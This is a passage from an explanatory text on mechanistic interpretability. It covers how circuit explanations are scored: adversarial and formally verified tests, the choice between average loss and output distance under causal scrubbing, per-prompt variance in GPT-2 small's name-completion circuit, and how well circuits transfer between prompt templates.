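A large network has too many permitted swaps to try them all, so *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) takes a large random sample. For each pair of a normal and a corrupted input, it replaces everything outside the circuit with its contribution on the corrupted input. It measures the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, which is zero when the two give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. The score is the maximum over the sample, or a high percentile, which is less sensitive to a single unusual pair. Even the maximum can miss failures on pairs outside the sample.

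A proof can cover the swaps that sampling misses. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used software that proves bounds on a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. They placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network and gave each a different input. Components outside the circuit took their activations from the full network's run, making this an interchange intervention whose source can be any input in a chosen region. The software checks whether the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every such source.

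They tested this on small image classifiers. They found circuits in two ordinary ways, by setting the activations outside the circuit to zero or to their mean, and then checked how often these circuits met the stricter standard.

| Image dataset | Zero-patched circuits that pass | Mean-patched circuits that pass | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
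| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all pass by construction. They were about the same size as the circuits the ordinary methods found, so those methods didn't fail because their circuits had too few components. However, the ordinary searches took well under a second, and the proof software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also holds only within the chosen region and tolerance.

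Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, searched for damaging interventions on a language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use, and trained a second network to predict which pieces matter on a given input. If the prediction is right, fully or partly removing any combination of the other pieces should not change the output. These interventions change weights instead of swapping activations between inputs, but they also require choosing among many supposedly harmless changes.

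One of their tests used the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for a small set of pieces that could produce this prediction, first without an adversary and then with an optimiser that searched for the most damaging way to remove the remaining pieces.

| How they chose the pieces | Pieces kept | Probability of "her", rest removed | Rest partly removed at random | Rest removed by the adversary |
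|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces do better than the whole model when everything else is removed, and better still under random removals. An average over random tests would have made them look like an excellent explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are enough to favour "her" but can't suppress the pathways that lead to other words. Removing everything else removes those competing pathways, which inflates the score. The adversary can keep those pathways and remove whatever normally suppresses them. A set of 14 pieces that the researchers chose using random removals also fell below 0.0005. A matching prompt about a prince gave a similar contrast between small and large sets.

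In announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers wrote that this result casts some doubt on the subnetworks most other methods find, since those methods often rely on random or resampled replacements with no adversary. The result is a good reason to run the test elsewhere, though the attack on the six pieces had to succeed on only one prompt at a time, so it could more easily exploit quirks of that prompt. The set of 150 held up much better under the same four-step attack, but the researchers had selected it to withstand that kind of attack.

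A longer search finds worse damage. When the researchers attacked their full decomposition on 128 passages of text, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A report of a worst-case score therefore needs to state how much searching was done, because a poor search can make an explanation look robust.

Bushnaq and colleagues would not want complete robustness. A network may contain many inactive mechanisms that each add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 of them each add +0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their sum is usually about 0.1 in either direction, which the network can tolerate. An unrestricted adversary can remove all the negative ones, which leaves a total of about 5 and overestimates the noise. The split-noise example underestimates the noise because it makes the parts independent.

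They compromise by making the adversary use the same removals on every passage in a batch. It then has to find a flaw that affects many inputs, and can't tune its removals to the noise on a single one. They have no firm answer for how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging it by the removals that researchers would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

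## Whether an explanation should match the average or each output

The false hypotheses in the previous examples passed because the test compared two averages, each measuring how far one network's answers are from the labels. A test can instead compare the two networks' answers directly. The developers of causal scrubbing considered this and preferred the average loss, but a commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* described the appendix's section on the question as "rather controversial even among the authors".

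### The case for explaining an average

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis always has to explain the average of some quantity over a set of inputs. That quantity is usually the loss, but the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* gives other examples, including a study of why a certain neuron in an image network responds more strongly to curves near a particular angle. Researchers can choose any scoring formula because the procedure treats it as one more step in the network's computation.

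Other interpretability work also often compares average performance. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that studies often measure a component's importance by comparing the model's performance with and without it.

Matching the average is a natural goal when the question is about an average. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one participant gave the example of asking why a network does well on a validation set (examples held back from training), in the hope of predicting whether it will also do well on other data. Answering that question doesn't obviously require explaining every output.

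The main argument against requiring an explanation to match each output is that some of what a network does is noise. The appendix gives the extreme case of an untrained network with random weights. Matching all of its outputs would mean explaining arbitrary detail, but its average loss has a short explanation, which is that the outputs are unrelated to the labels. Similarly, the claim that neither bit matters is false as a description of the outputs of the XOR network that always returns the first bit. But it reasonably explains why that network is right only half the time, since the first bit alone gives no information about whether the two bits differ.

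Trained networks are noisy too, particularly when they store several quantities in the same activations. The earlier network's output, for example, contains noise of +2 or −2 and a useful term of +1 or −1. One hypothesis explains everything except the noise, so scrubbing replaces the noise with a random draw. A second hypothesis explains everything except the useful term. Under squared error, the two comparisons rank these hypotheses in opposite orders.

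| What the hypothesis leaves out | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Mean squared distance between the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noise | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The useful term | 4 | 6 | 2 |

A researcher who wants to know why the network performs as well as it does would prefer the hypothesis that leaves out the noise. That hypothesis also scores better on average loss, but the one that reproduces the noise and misses the useful part scores better on the distance between outputs.

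The average loss can still reveal noise that the network handles in some organised way. Suppose another component cancels half of the noise, so that only +1 or −1 remains and the loss is 1. If a hypothesis leaves both the noise and the correction unexplained, and scrubbing draws them from different inputs, the correction no longer matches the noise and the loss rises to 5. The developers therefore find it reassuring when a hypothesis with an unexplained noise term reproduces the loss, because it suggests that the network does nothing to handle the noise. This depends on the separate draws, because with a shared draw the correction would still work and the loss would stay at 1.

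### The case for comparing outputs

*All of eca's Comments + Replies*, a collection of one user's comments on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of how the average can mislead. A network has learned to output something very close to sin(*x*), but the researcher scores it on an unusual subset of the data where every label is 0. Its squared error averages 0.5 over a full cycle. A hypothesis permits swaps that change the output to cos(*x*), whose squared error also averages 0.5. The average loss is therefore the same, even though the mean squared distance between the two curves is 1.

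eca describes this hypothesis as recovering 100% of the performance, although the loss-recovered formula again gives zero divided by zero, because shuffling identical labels doesn't change the loss. Causal scrubbing also draws replacements at random, so it wouldn't usually produce a clean cosine. But if the hypothesis treats inputs a quarter of a cycle apart as equivalent, the scrubbed output is sin(*x*), cos(*x*), −sin(*x*) or −cos(*x*), each a quarter of the time. The loss is still 0.5, and the mean squared distance from the original output is still 1.

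Lawrence Chan, one of the developers, replied to eca that researchers can choose a metric that matches what they want to explain. To explain why the network computes a sine, they should use |sin(*x*) − output|, and the cosine would fail. If they use squared error against the labels, they are explaining why a sine fits these labels as badly as it does, and a cosine fits them equally badly.

The reply works if the researcher already knows that the network computes a sine. As eca pointed out, researchers studying an unfamiliar network usually don't know what function it computes, so they can't write that metric down. But they can always compare the scrubbed output with the original, even on unlabelled data. eca suggested favouring hypotheses that do well on both loss and output distance.

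Lucius Bushnaq, later first author on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made a similar argument in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. He proposed measuring the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs, or keeping the usual loss but using the original network's outputs as the labels. Two networks can be equally far from the labels and still give very different answers, but a direct comparison will show that difference on at least some inputs. He did not strongly object to reporting a single number, as long as it summarised a comparison between the networks.

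Bushnaq also rejected the argument about noise. If a researcher claims that some combination of activations computes one function, but it actually computes that function plus a bit of another, the claim is wrong and the score should reflect this. Otherwise researchers could dismiss the failures of almost any hypothesis as random fluctuations. The split-noise example supports this worry, because the unexplained noise in it compensated for an entire missing mechanism.

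He also argued that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may matter a lot on another. A leftover memorised response might help and hurt equally often on the validation set, then ruin performance on new data. A rule that rarely helps on the validation set might be crucial elsewhere. He expected this to be fairly common, because a general solution often includes checks for exceptions that rarely occur in a narrow dataset. A researcher who ignored everything that left the loss unchanged would miss those checks and might wrongly conclude that the network had learned only a narrow solution.

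The offset network shows how such a prediction can go wrong. Suppose the last number, which is irrelevant under the false hypothesis, is always 50 in some new data. If the network added up the first three numbers and then 2, its answers would be 48 too low. But it also adds the last number, so its error is still 2.

### Four ways to score the same swaps

The offset task also lets us compare different scores on the same swaps. We use the version whose last element is −1, 0 or 1. Each formula below starts from the results of single swaps, and the vertical bars mean absolute value.

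difference of mean losses = | mean over all inputs and swaps of (scrubbed loss − original loss) |

mean absolute change per input = mean over inputs of | mean over swaps of (scrubbed loss − original loss) |

mean absolute change per swap = mean over all inputs and swaps of | scrubbed loss − original loss |

mean output distance = mean over all inputs and swaps of the distance between the original and scrubbed outputs

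The table compares the network that adds 2 too many with networks that add 1 too many or make no mistake. The loss is absolute error, and the output distance is the absolute difference between the two answers.

| Measure | Network makes no mistake | Adds 1 too many | Adds 2 too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of mean losses | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Mean absolute change per input | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
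| Mean absolute change per swap | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Mean output distance | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The hypothesis is wrong about the last element in the same way each time, and the swaps move the answers by the same amounts, but only the output distance stays constant. The other measures also depend on where the labels are, so they miss a swap that moves an answer from 1 above the label to 1 below it.

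In each column, the difference of mean losses is no larger than the change per input, which is no larger than the change per swap. This is always true because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values. For example, changes of +1 and −1 average to 0, but their sizes average to 1. Changes can cancel across both inputs and swaps in the difference of mean losses, only across swaps in the change per input, and not at all in the change per swap. Two of these measures are equal only if the extra averaging step never combined changes of opposite sign.

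With absolute error, the change per swap also can't exceed the output distance, since moving an answer by 2 can't change its distance from the label by more than 2. The output distance can't exceed the sum of the original and scrubbed losses, because you can get from one answer to the other via the label. So if both networks are almost always right, their answers must almost always agree. This supports eca's claim that low loss and close outputs become the same requirement as the original loss approaches zero.

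Under other losses, the output distance isn't always the largest number. If a swap moves an answer from 2 above the label to 4 above it, the squared error rises by 12, but the squared distance between the answers is 4.

### Comparing probabilities

For a network that outputs probabilities, such as a language model, the usual output distance is the KL divergence. On a single input it is:

KL divergence = sum over possible answers of [original probability × ln(original probability / scrubbed probability)]

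Suppose a model gives the next word as "tea" with probability 0.5, "coffee" with 0.4 and "milk" with 0.1. A swap changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the correct word is "tea", the log loss is 0.69 both before and after the swap, so every measure based on the loss shows no change, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.42.

If the correct word is "coffee", the swap raises the log loss by 1.39, and if it's "milk", the swap lowers it by the same amount. The average effect therefore depends on how often each word really comes next:

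- If "coffee" follows 40% of the time and "milk" 10%, as the original model predicted, the log loss rises by 0.42 on average, which is exactly the KL divergence.
- If they each follow 25% of the time, the increases and decreases cancel and the average loss doesn't change.

The two measures match in the first case because they average the same logarithms with the same weights. The KL divergence weights them by the original model's probabilities, while the average change in log loss weights them by how often each answer is correct. If the model's probabilities are right for every input, these weights are the same. The rise in average loss then equals the mean KL divergence, provided that the choice of swaps doesn't use information about the labels, as it did in the hash game. So cancellation across many examples requires the model's probabilities to be wrong, not just the model to be unsure.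 A small rise in the log loss of a well-calibrated language model is therefore more reassuring than the limit from the original loss would suggest, although a model can be well calibrated overall and still give the wrong probabilities on particular inputs.

The KL divergence can also be tiny when the loss changes a lot. If a swap cuts the probability of a rare word from 1% to 0.1% and scales up the rest in proportion, the log loss rises by 2.3 whenever that word is correct. The KL divergence is only about 0.014, because the original model gave the word only a 1% probability. A low KL divergence might therefore mislead someone studying rare but serious mistakes.

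Another commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed out that if a network outputs a single number and the researcher compares the overall distributions of outputs before and after scrubbing, the KL divergence will typically be infinite, because the two sets of numbers don't coincide exactly. Using an ordinary distance between the outputs for the same input before and after scrubbing avoids this. Pairing the outputs this way also detects changes that don't affect the overall distribution. In the XOR example, the network returns 0 and 1 equally often before and after the swaps, even though half of the individual answers change.

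One of the post's authors agreed that KL divergence would be an improvement but thought that errors could still cancel, mainly because of averaging. KL divergence is never negative, though, so a large value on one input can't offset a large value on another. Errors can still cancel if the researcher averages the outputs over swaps before comparing them with the original. In the offset task, the scrubbed answers for an input ending in 0 are 1 below, equal to and 1 above the original answer. Their average equals the original answer, so the distance would wrongly come out as zero. Measuring the distance for each swap before averaging avoids this, although a low mean may still include a few large distances.

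Noise makes the output distance harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the hypothesis that leaves out only the noise has a scrubbed loss of 4 and a mean squared output distance of 8. The hypothesis from the split-noise example, which draws the two halves of the noise separately and also omits the useful term, has the same loss and distance. In both cases, the scrubbed errors are unrelated to the original errors, so the mean squared distance is the sum of the original and scrubbed losses. Requiring an output distance close to zero would rule out both hypotheses, but a distance of 8 doesn't show whether an explanation of a noisy network is good or bad.

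### Parts that cancel inside the network

Matching every output still doesn't guarantee that an explanation covers everything the network does. Chan's example was a network with three components whose contributions add up:

output = sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*)

The components are A, B and C, where C has the minus sign. A hypothesis that only A matters predicts every output correctly. It also passes causal scrubbing under the default rule that irrelevant activations feeding the same step share one random draw. B and C then both take their values from one other input, where they still cancel, so the output remains sin(*x*) and all four measures are zero.

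With separate draws for B and C, the cancellation fails, which adds 1 to the mean squared distance from the original output over a full cycle. The test reveals the omission only if the researcher chooses this stricter form of sampling.

The omission matters to anyone who wants to edit the network. Under the hypothesis, removing B should have no effect, but it reduces the output to sin(*x*) − sin(*x*), which is zero. Removing C doubles the output. The omission would also matter on new inputs where C stopped responding. Chan compared this with the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads back up others.

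Chan thought researchers would accept fewer false hypotheses if they compared outputs instead of losses, but he saw two drawbacks. They would have to explain a lot of noise, and they would be using a measure, such as KL divergence or squared distance, that people rarely care about for its own sake, whereas they usually do care about what a loss measures. He still encouraged researchers to check several metrics. If a circuit does well on one and badly on all the others, they have probably fitted it too closely to that one.

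### Which comparison suits which question

An explanation of a score, such as a network's loss on a validation set, should predict the average. Requiring it to reproduce every output would reject some good explanations. But a matching average is weak evidence that the explanation is right, as the offset network shows. If the changes on single swaps are all small, there was little to cancel, but if they are large, the researcher has to show that they are noise. Bushnaq's objection is strongest when nobody has tried to show this.

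Output distance is the better choice when the question is what function the network computes. A researcher can only choose a metric such as |sin(*x*) − output| after forming an idea of the function, and by then the original network's outputs provide much the same test. A claim about which components compute the function also requires that the components behave as predicted when the researcher changes them separately, as the three sine components show.

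Predicting behaviour on new data is the hardest case, and both sides of the dispute appealed to it. Defenders of the average wanted to ignore noise that won't affect generalisation, while Bushnaq worried that what looks like noise on the old data might determine behaviour on the new data. A researcher can't settle this with either measure using only the old data. But output distance needs no labels, so a researcher who has some of the new inputs can run the same swaps on them and check whether the supposed noise is still harmless.

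Researchers can also test predictions directly, though an average over predictions can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested whether interpretability tools help one AI model predict another's behaviour, and found no overall benefit across two target models and three families of predictor. The tools helped in some cases. In one, a tool described the target model as probably generating a random integer between two limits, which helped the predictor trace an error to misleading parameter names. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which offset the gains.

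## Language-model circuits that match the average prompt but not each prompt

Much of the evidence from trained language models concerns the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which reproduced 87% of the full model's average logit difference. Researchers have since scored this circuit one prompt at a time and disagreed about what the results mean. They have also found that a model can complete the same task in different ways depending on how the prompt is worded.

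### How the circuit is supposed to work

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object, like "Mary" in the earlier example, where John hands her a drink. They made their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and things. The full model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of these prompts.

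A model can solve the task by finding all the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. According to the hypothesis, three main groups of attention heads carry out these steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to make the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The 26 heads also include backup name movers, which take over only when researchers disable the usual ones, and negative name movers, which make the correct answer less likely.

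The average activations that replaced everything outside the circuit came from prompts with three different names. No name repeats in these prompts, so the averages preserve the sentence's grammar but carry no information about which name to remove.

The first two names can come in either order. If A is the correct answer and B is the other name, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" has the pattern ABBA, and the same sentence beginning "When John and Mary" has the pattern BABA. The three-step procedure solves both patterns.

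### One score for each prompt

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. When they disabled connections instead of whole heads, the scores rose substantially. The test closest to the hypothesis, which matched both its connections and its word positions, gave a median score well over 100%. Scores fell when they replaced the average activations with activations from a single three-name prompt, and rose as they averaged over more three-name prompts.

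They then returned to a procedure much like the original one and gave each prompt its own percentage, which they call the logit difference recovered. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were systematically higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argued that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average. Otherwise, it is at least partly tuned to balance scores far above 100% against scores below zero. This tuning can be unintentional. Wang and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the average logit difference, and this method can't distinguish a head that helps on every prompt from one that offsets an error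 elsewhere.

### Three prompts and two averages

Some of the extreme scores come from the division. Suppose we test a circuit on three prompts.

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Gap | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | −1 | 75% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | −1 | 75% |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | +0.9 | 1,000% |

The ratio of means, the formula behind the published 87%, divides the circuit's total of 7 by the model's total of 8.1 and gives 86%. The mean of ratios averages the last column and gives 383%. The third prompt has the smallest gap, but it dominates the mean of ratios because the model's logit difference on that prompt is so close to zero. If that difference were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the mean of ratios would be −283%, while the ratio of means would rise only to 89%.

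The ratio of means is much more stable, but it allows gaps of opposite sign to cancel. The overshoot on the third prompt offsets most of the shortfall on one of the others. If we ignore the signs, the gaps add up to 2.9, or 36% of the model's total, whereas a score of 86% suggests an error of only 14%.

### The case that the variation is harmless

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the variation between prompts is largely benign. They pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, and measure how much the output changes between the two:

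behaviour = (score on the prompt) − (score on its corrupted version)

baseline-adjusted faithfulness = (circuit's behaviour) / (full model's behaviour)

unfaithfulness = | 1 − baseline-adjusted faithfulness |

Their main example is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. A phrase such as "The books from the shops" takes a plural verb, and its corrupted version, "The book from the shops", takes a singular one. The score is the probability of verbs with the right number minus that of verbs with the wrong number. To find a circuit, they estimate how much each connection contributes to the behaviour and keep the ones that contribute most.

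Very high unfaithfulness usually occurred on prompts where the full model's behaviour was close to zero. The unnormalised absolute difference between the circuit's behaviour and the model's tended instead to grow with the size of the behaviour. So on the prompts with the worst scores, the circuit's output was typically no further from the model's than on other prompts.

They checked these correlations on three tasks and two models, across many circuit sizes. The results were mostly consistent, although many of the correlations were not statistically significant. On a task about choosing a later year, the gap first rose and then fell as the behaviour got stronger, so they left out the prompts with the strongest behaviour. The fall weakens the claim that the gap keeps growing, but not the claim that prompts with near-zero behaviour have unremarkable gaps.

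They also found a separate circuit for each prompt. If the variation came from one averaged circuit suiting some prompts better than others, this should have removed most of it. But unfaithfulness still varied widely. It reached about 20 on prompt 78 in their dataset, while most prompts from the same template had low scores.

Prompt 78 also shows how unstable a score on one input can be. A circuit of only 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 on this prompt, but the score rose to around 80 for larger circuits, even though adding connections should bring a circuit closer to the full model. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence, just as two very different curves can cross at a point.

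They therefore define pessimistic unfaithfulness as the worst value at the current circuit size or any larger one:

pessimistic unfaithfulness at size *m* = maximum unfaithfulness over all sizes from *m* up to the full network

Under this definition, prompt 78 also scores around 80 at 31 connections. The measure never rises as the circuit grows, which makes trends easier to see. But it describes a whole series of circuits, so it can make a small circuit look bad because a larger one in the series does badly. The ordinary scores showed the same general trends with more noise.

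### Why weak behaviour gets worse percentages

A small denominator doesn't fully explain the pattern. If every connection's contribution shrank in proportion to the behaviour's strength, the circuit would recover the same percentage on every prompt. Wu and colleagues found that on prompts with stronger behaviour, the most important connections contribute much more, while the many minor ones contribute only slightly more. They call this selective contribution scaling. The following numbers are invented to illustrate it.

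| Prompt | Contribution of the circuit | Contribution of everything else | Full model's behaviour | Share recovered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong behaviour | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Weak behaviour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The circuit has a smaller gap on the second prompt but recovers a much smaller share. A reader comparing the two percentages would wrongly conclude that the circuit matches the model's output less closely on the second prompt.

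However, behaviour can also be close to zero because large contributions inside the network cancel. In the earlier three-prompt example, the model's 0.1 might be the sum of +1 from the circuit and −0.9 from everything else. The 1,000% score exaggerates the error, but the circuit would still be missing a mechanism almost as strong as the one it contains. Wu and colleagues rank contributions by absolute size, so their measure of how evenly the contributions are spread doesn't distinguish this case from one where every contribution is small. The negative name movers show that GPT-2 small has components that work against each other.

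### What the reply leaves open

The reply gives good reason to largely discount the scores in the tens of thousands of percent, because a percentage that large describes a circuit's error poorly unless the gap is reported with it. But several of the earlier findings don't depend on such outliers.

The interquartile range ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so a handful of near-zero denominators can't explain it. Such values are probably uncommon anyway, because GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. At that average, 50 percentage points correspond to a difference of about 1.8 logits. Ordinary variation in the denominator may still account for part of the range.

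Miller and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer for a circuit that completes Python documentation, and found that it varied widely between prompts. This score isn't a ratio, so the variation can't come from dividing by a small number, but some of it may come from the full model being more confident on some prompts than on others.

The separate circuits show that scores can vary widely without any balancing between prompts, but they don't rule out balancing in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A circuit that researchers find from one prompt isn't necessarily the best circuit for that prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) searched for circuits of 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Circuits from single prompts recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on those prompts, while one circuit from the whole dataset recovered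 about 65% of the model's overall performance. In one case, the search failed on a prompt, but circuits found from paraphrases of it worked on the original. Wu and Barez blame noise in the estimates of each connection's importance, which averaging over many prompts smooths out. Some separate circuits may therefore score poorly because the search missed important connections.

Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means for whole datasets because the usual search methods average contributions over prompts, so the circuit is meant to explain the total behaviour. They also want prompts with weak behaviour to count for less. Both are good reasons to prefer it to the mean of ratios, but neither requires gaps of opposite sign to cancel. Adding up the absolute values of the gaps and dividing by the model's total, as in the 36% calculation above, also stops weak prompts from dominating.

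Wu and Barez take another approach and limit each prompt's score to between 0 and 1:

bounded score = 1 − min( | full model − circuit | / | full model − corrupted baseline |, 1 )

The comparison with baseline-adjusted faithfulness uses three multiple-choice marketing questions put to a small Llama model. The result for the model or the circuit is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The baseline is the full model's result on the corrupted prompt.

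| Question | Full model | Corrupted baseline | Circuit | Baseline-adjusted faithfulness | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Second | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Third | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

The bounded score stops extreme values from dominating an average and overshoots from offsetting shortfalls, but it can still be hard to interpret. The first and third questions both score 0, yet the gap is 0.14 on the first and 1.09 on the third. On the third, the model gives nearly all its probability to the right answer, while the circuit favours the wrong ones.

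### The gap between ABBA and BABA

The difference between the two name orders is harder to attribute to small denominators, because Miller and colleagues found it with the ratio of means as well as the mean of ratios. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, report a similar gap for newly discovered circuits. They kept the 5% of GPT-2 small's connections with the highest importance, averaged over ABBA prompts, BABA prompts or both. They estimated importance both by disabling each connection directly and by using gradients to approximate the effect of disabling it. All the scores below are baseline-adjusted faithfulness.

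| How they measured importance | Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on ABBA | Score on BABA | Score on both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gradients | BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradients | Both | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Direct disabling | ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Direct disabling | BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Direct disabling | Both | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

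In the last row, the score of 0.94 on both orders together hides a score of only 0.57 on ABBA prompts. The combined score in every row is within 0.03 of the BABA score, so ABBA prompts seem to carry little weight in it. Either the combined test set has few of them or their share of the denominator is small.

The table also shows that the two orders don't always need separate circuits. With direct disabling, the circuit found on BABA prompts scores 0.93 on ABBA prompts, which is higher than the ABBA circuit's own score. A circuit of the same size can therefore handle both orders well, but the search on the combined prompts didn't find one.

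### Different inputs to the same head

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how the two orders differ inside GPT-2 small. Its method traces a circuit from a single run on one prompt. It starts from the attention heads that directly affect the answer and examines why each one attends to a particular word. It splits the information reaching the head into small signals, each from one earlier component along one direction in the activations. It then removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's connections, and the method repeats the process on the earlier heads.

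They traced indirect-object prompts with both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. When they grouped the resulting circuits by similarity, GPT-2 small's split cleanly by name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. Pythia-160M's circuits instead formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

In GPT-2 small, head 9.9, one of the name movers, receives different signals on BABA and ABBA prompts. On BABA prompts, the correct name is the second of the pair. Four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. On ABBA prompts, the correct name comes first, so that signal wouldn't identify it. The head instead relies on more general cues about parallel structure and repetition.

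A circuit that lists only heads would include head 9.9 for both orders and miss this difference. The verbal descriptions need some caution because one language model wrote them and another judged them. Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed their test for having a meaningful description. But the split into two groups doesn't depend on the descriptions, because Franco and colleagues compared the circuits using only the connections and directions.

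### Different templates and different circuits

Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence on templates with their own method. They ranked connections separately for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none between groups. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object and later-year tasks and in Pythia-160M, although some of the later-year templates were not clearly separated.

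A circuit found on one prompt can favour the wrong verb form on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent", an unfinished phrase in which the parent is the subject of the next verb. The full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.072, but the circuit from the senators prompt favoured the wrong form by 0.224. When they ran the circuit from the teachers prompt on the senators prompt, it still favoured the correct form, by 0.257 compared with the full model's 0.353.

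They argue that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. Someone who edits a circuit after testing it on a few templates can't be sure how the edit will affect the model's behavior on a new one. They also examined models trained to use very few non-zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits. In these models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes.

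Low overlap alone doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. Rai and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Even circuits from separate halves of the same set of prompts scored only 0.58, while randomly chosen circuits of the same size scored 0.026. A more direct test is whether a circuit from one kind of prompt still reproduces the model's behaviour on another kind.

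### How well circuits transfer

Rai and colleagues ran this test on 32 variants of four tasks in three models. The variants changed the wording, the difficulty or the kinds of words in the prompt, but not the task. Besides indirect objects and addition, the tasks were entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and names the contents of one box. In sequence completion, it continues a repeated list.

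For each pair of variants, they tested each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts and compared its score with that of the circuit derived from those prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit's score was lower by more than an estimate of sampling noise.

| Task | Transfers in both directions | Transfers in one direction | Transfers in neither direction |
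|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93. When labels such as "Person X" replaced the names in indirect-object prompts, circuits failed to transfer in either direction in all three models. But circuits for sequence completion transferred every time, so changing the prompt doesn't always lead to a different circuit.

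Transfer in one direction is the hardest result to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. They treat only the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions as strong evidence for different mechanisms. Median overlap was somewhat lower in these pairs (0.45), but it was almost the same in pairs with transfer in one direction (0.55) and pairs with transfer in both (0.54).

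The test also counts only shortfalls as failures. In the same Qwen model, a circuit from lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, compared with 1.11 for the dedicated circuit. The test counts this as a successful transfer, even though the circuit produces almost twice the model's behaviour. The table would probably contain more failures if overshooting counted too.

### How an averaged circuit can misdescribe every group

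Standard search methods average each connection's importance over all the prompts before choosing a circuit, so cancellation can happen before anyone scores the circuit. Suppose two templates are equally common and the contributions of four connections add together.

| Connection | Contribution on template 1 | Contribution on template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 5 |
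| R | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| S | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Full model | 20 | 12 | 16 |

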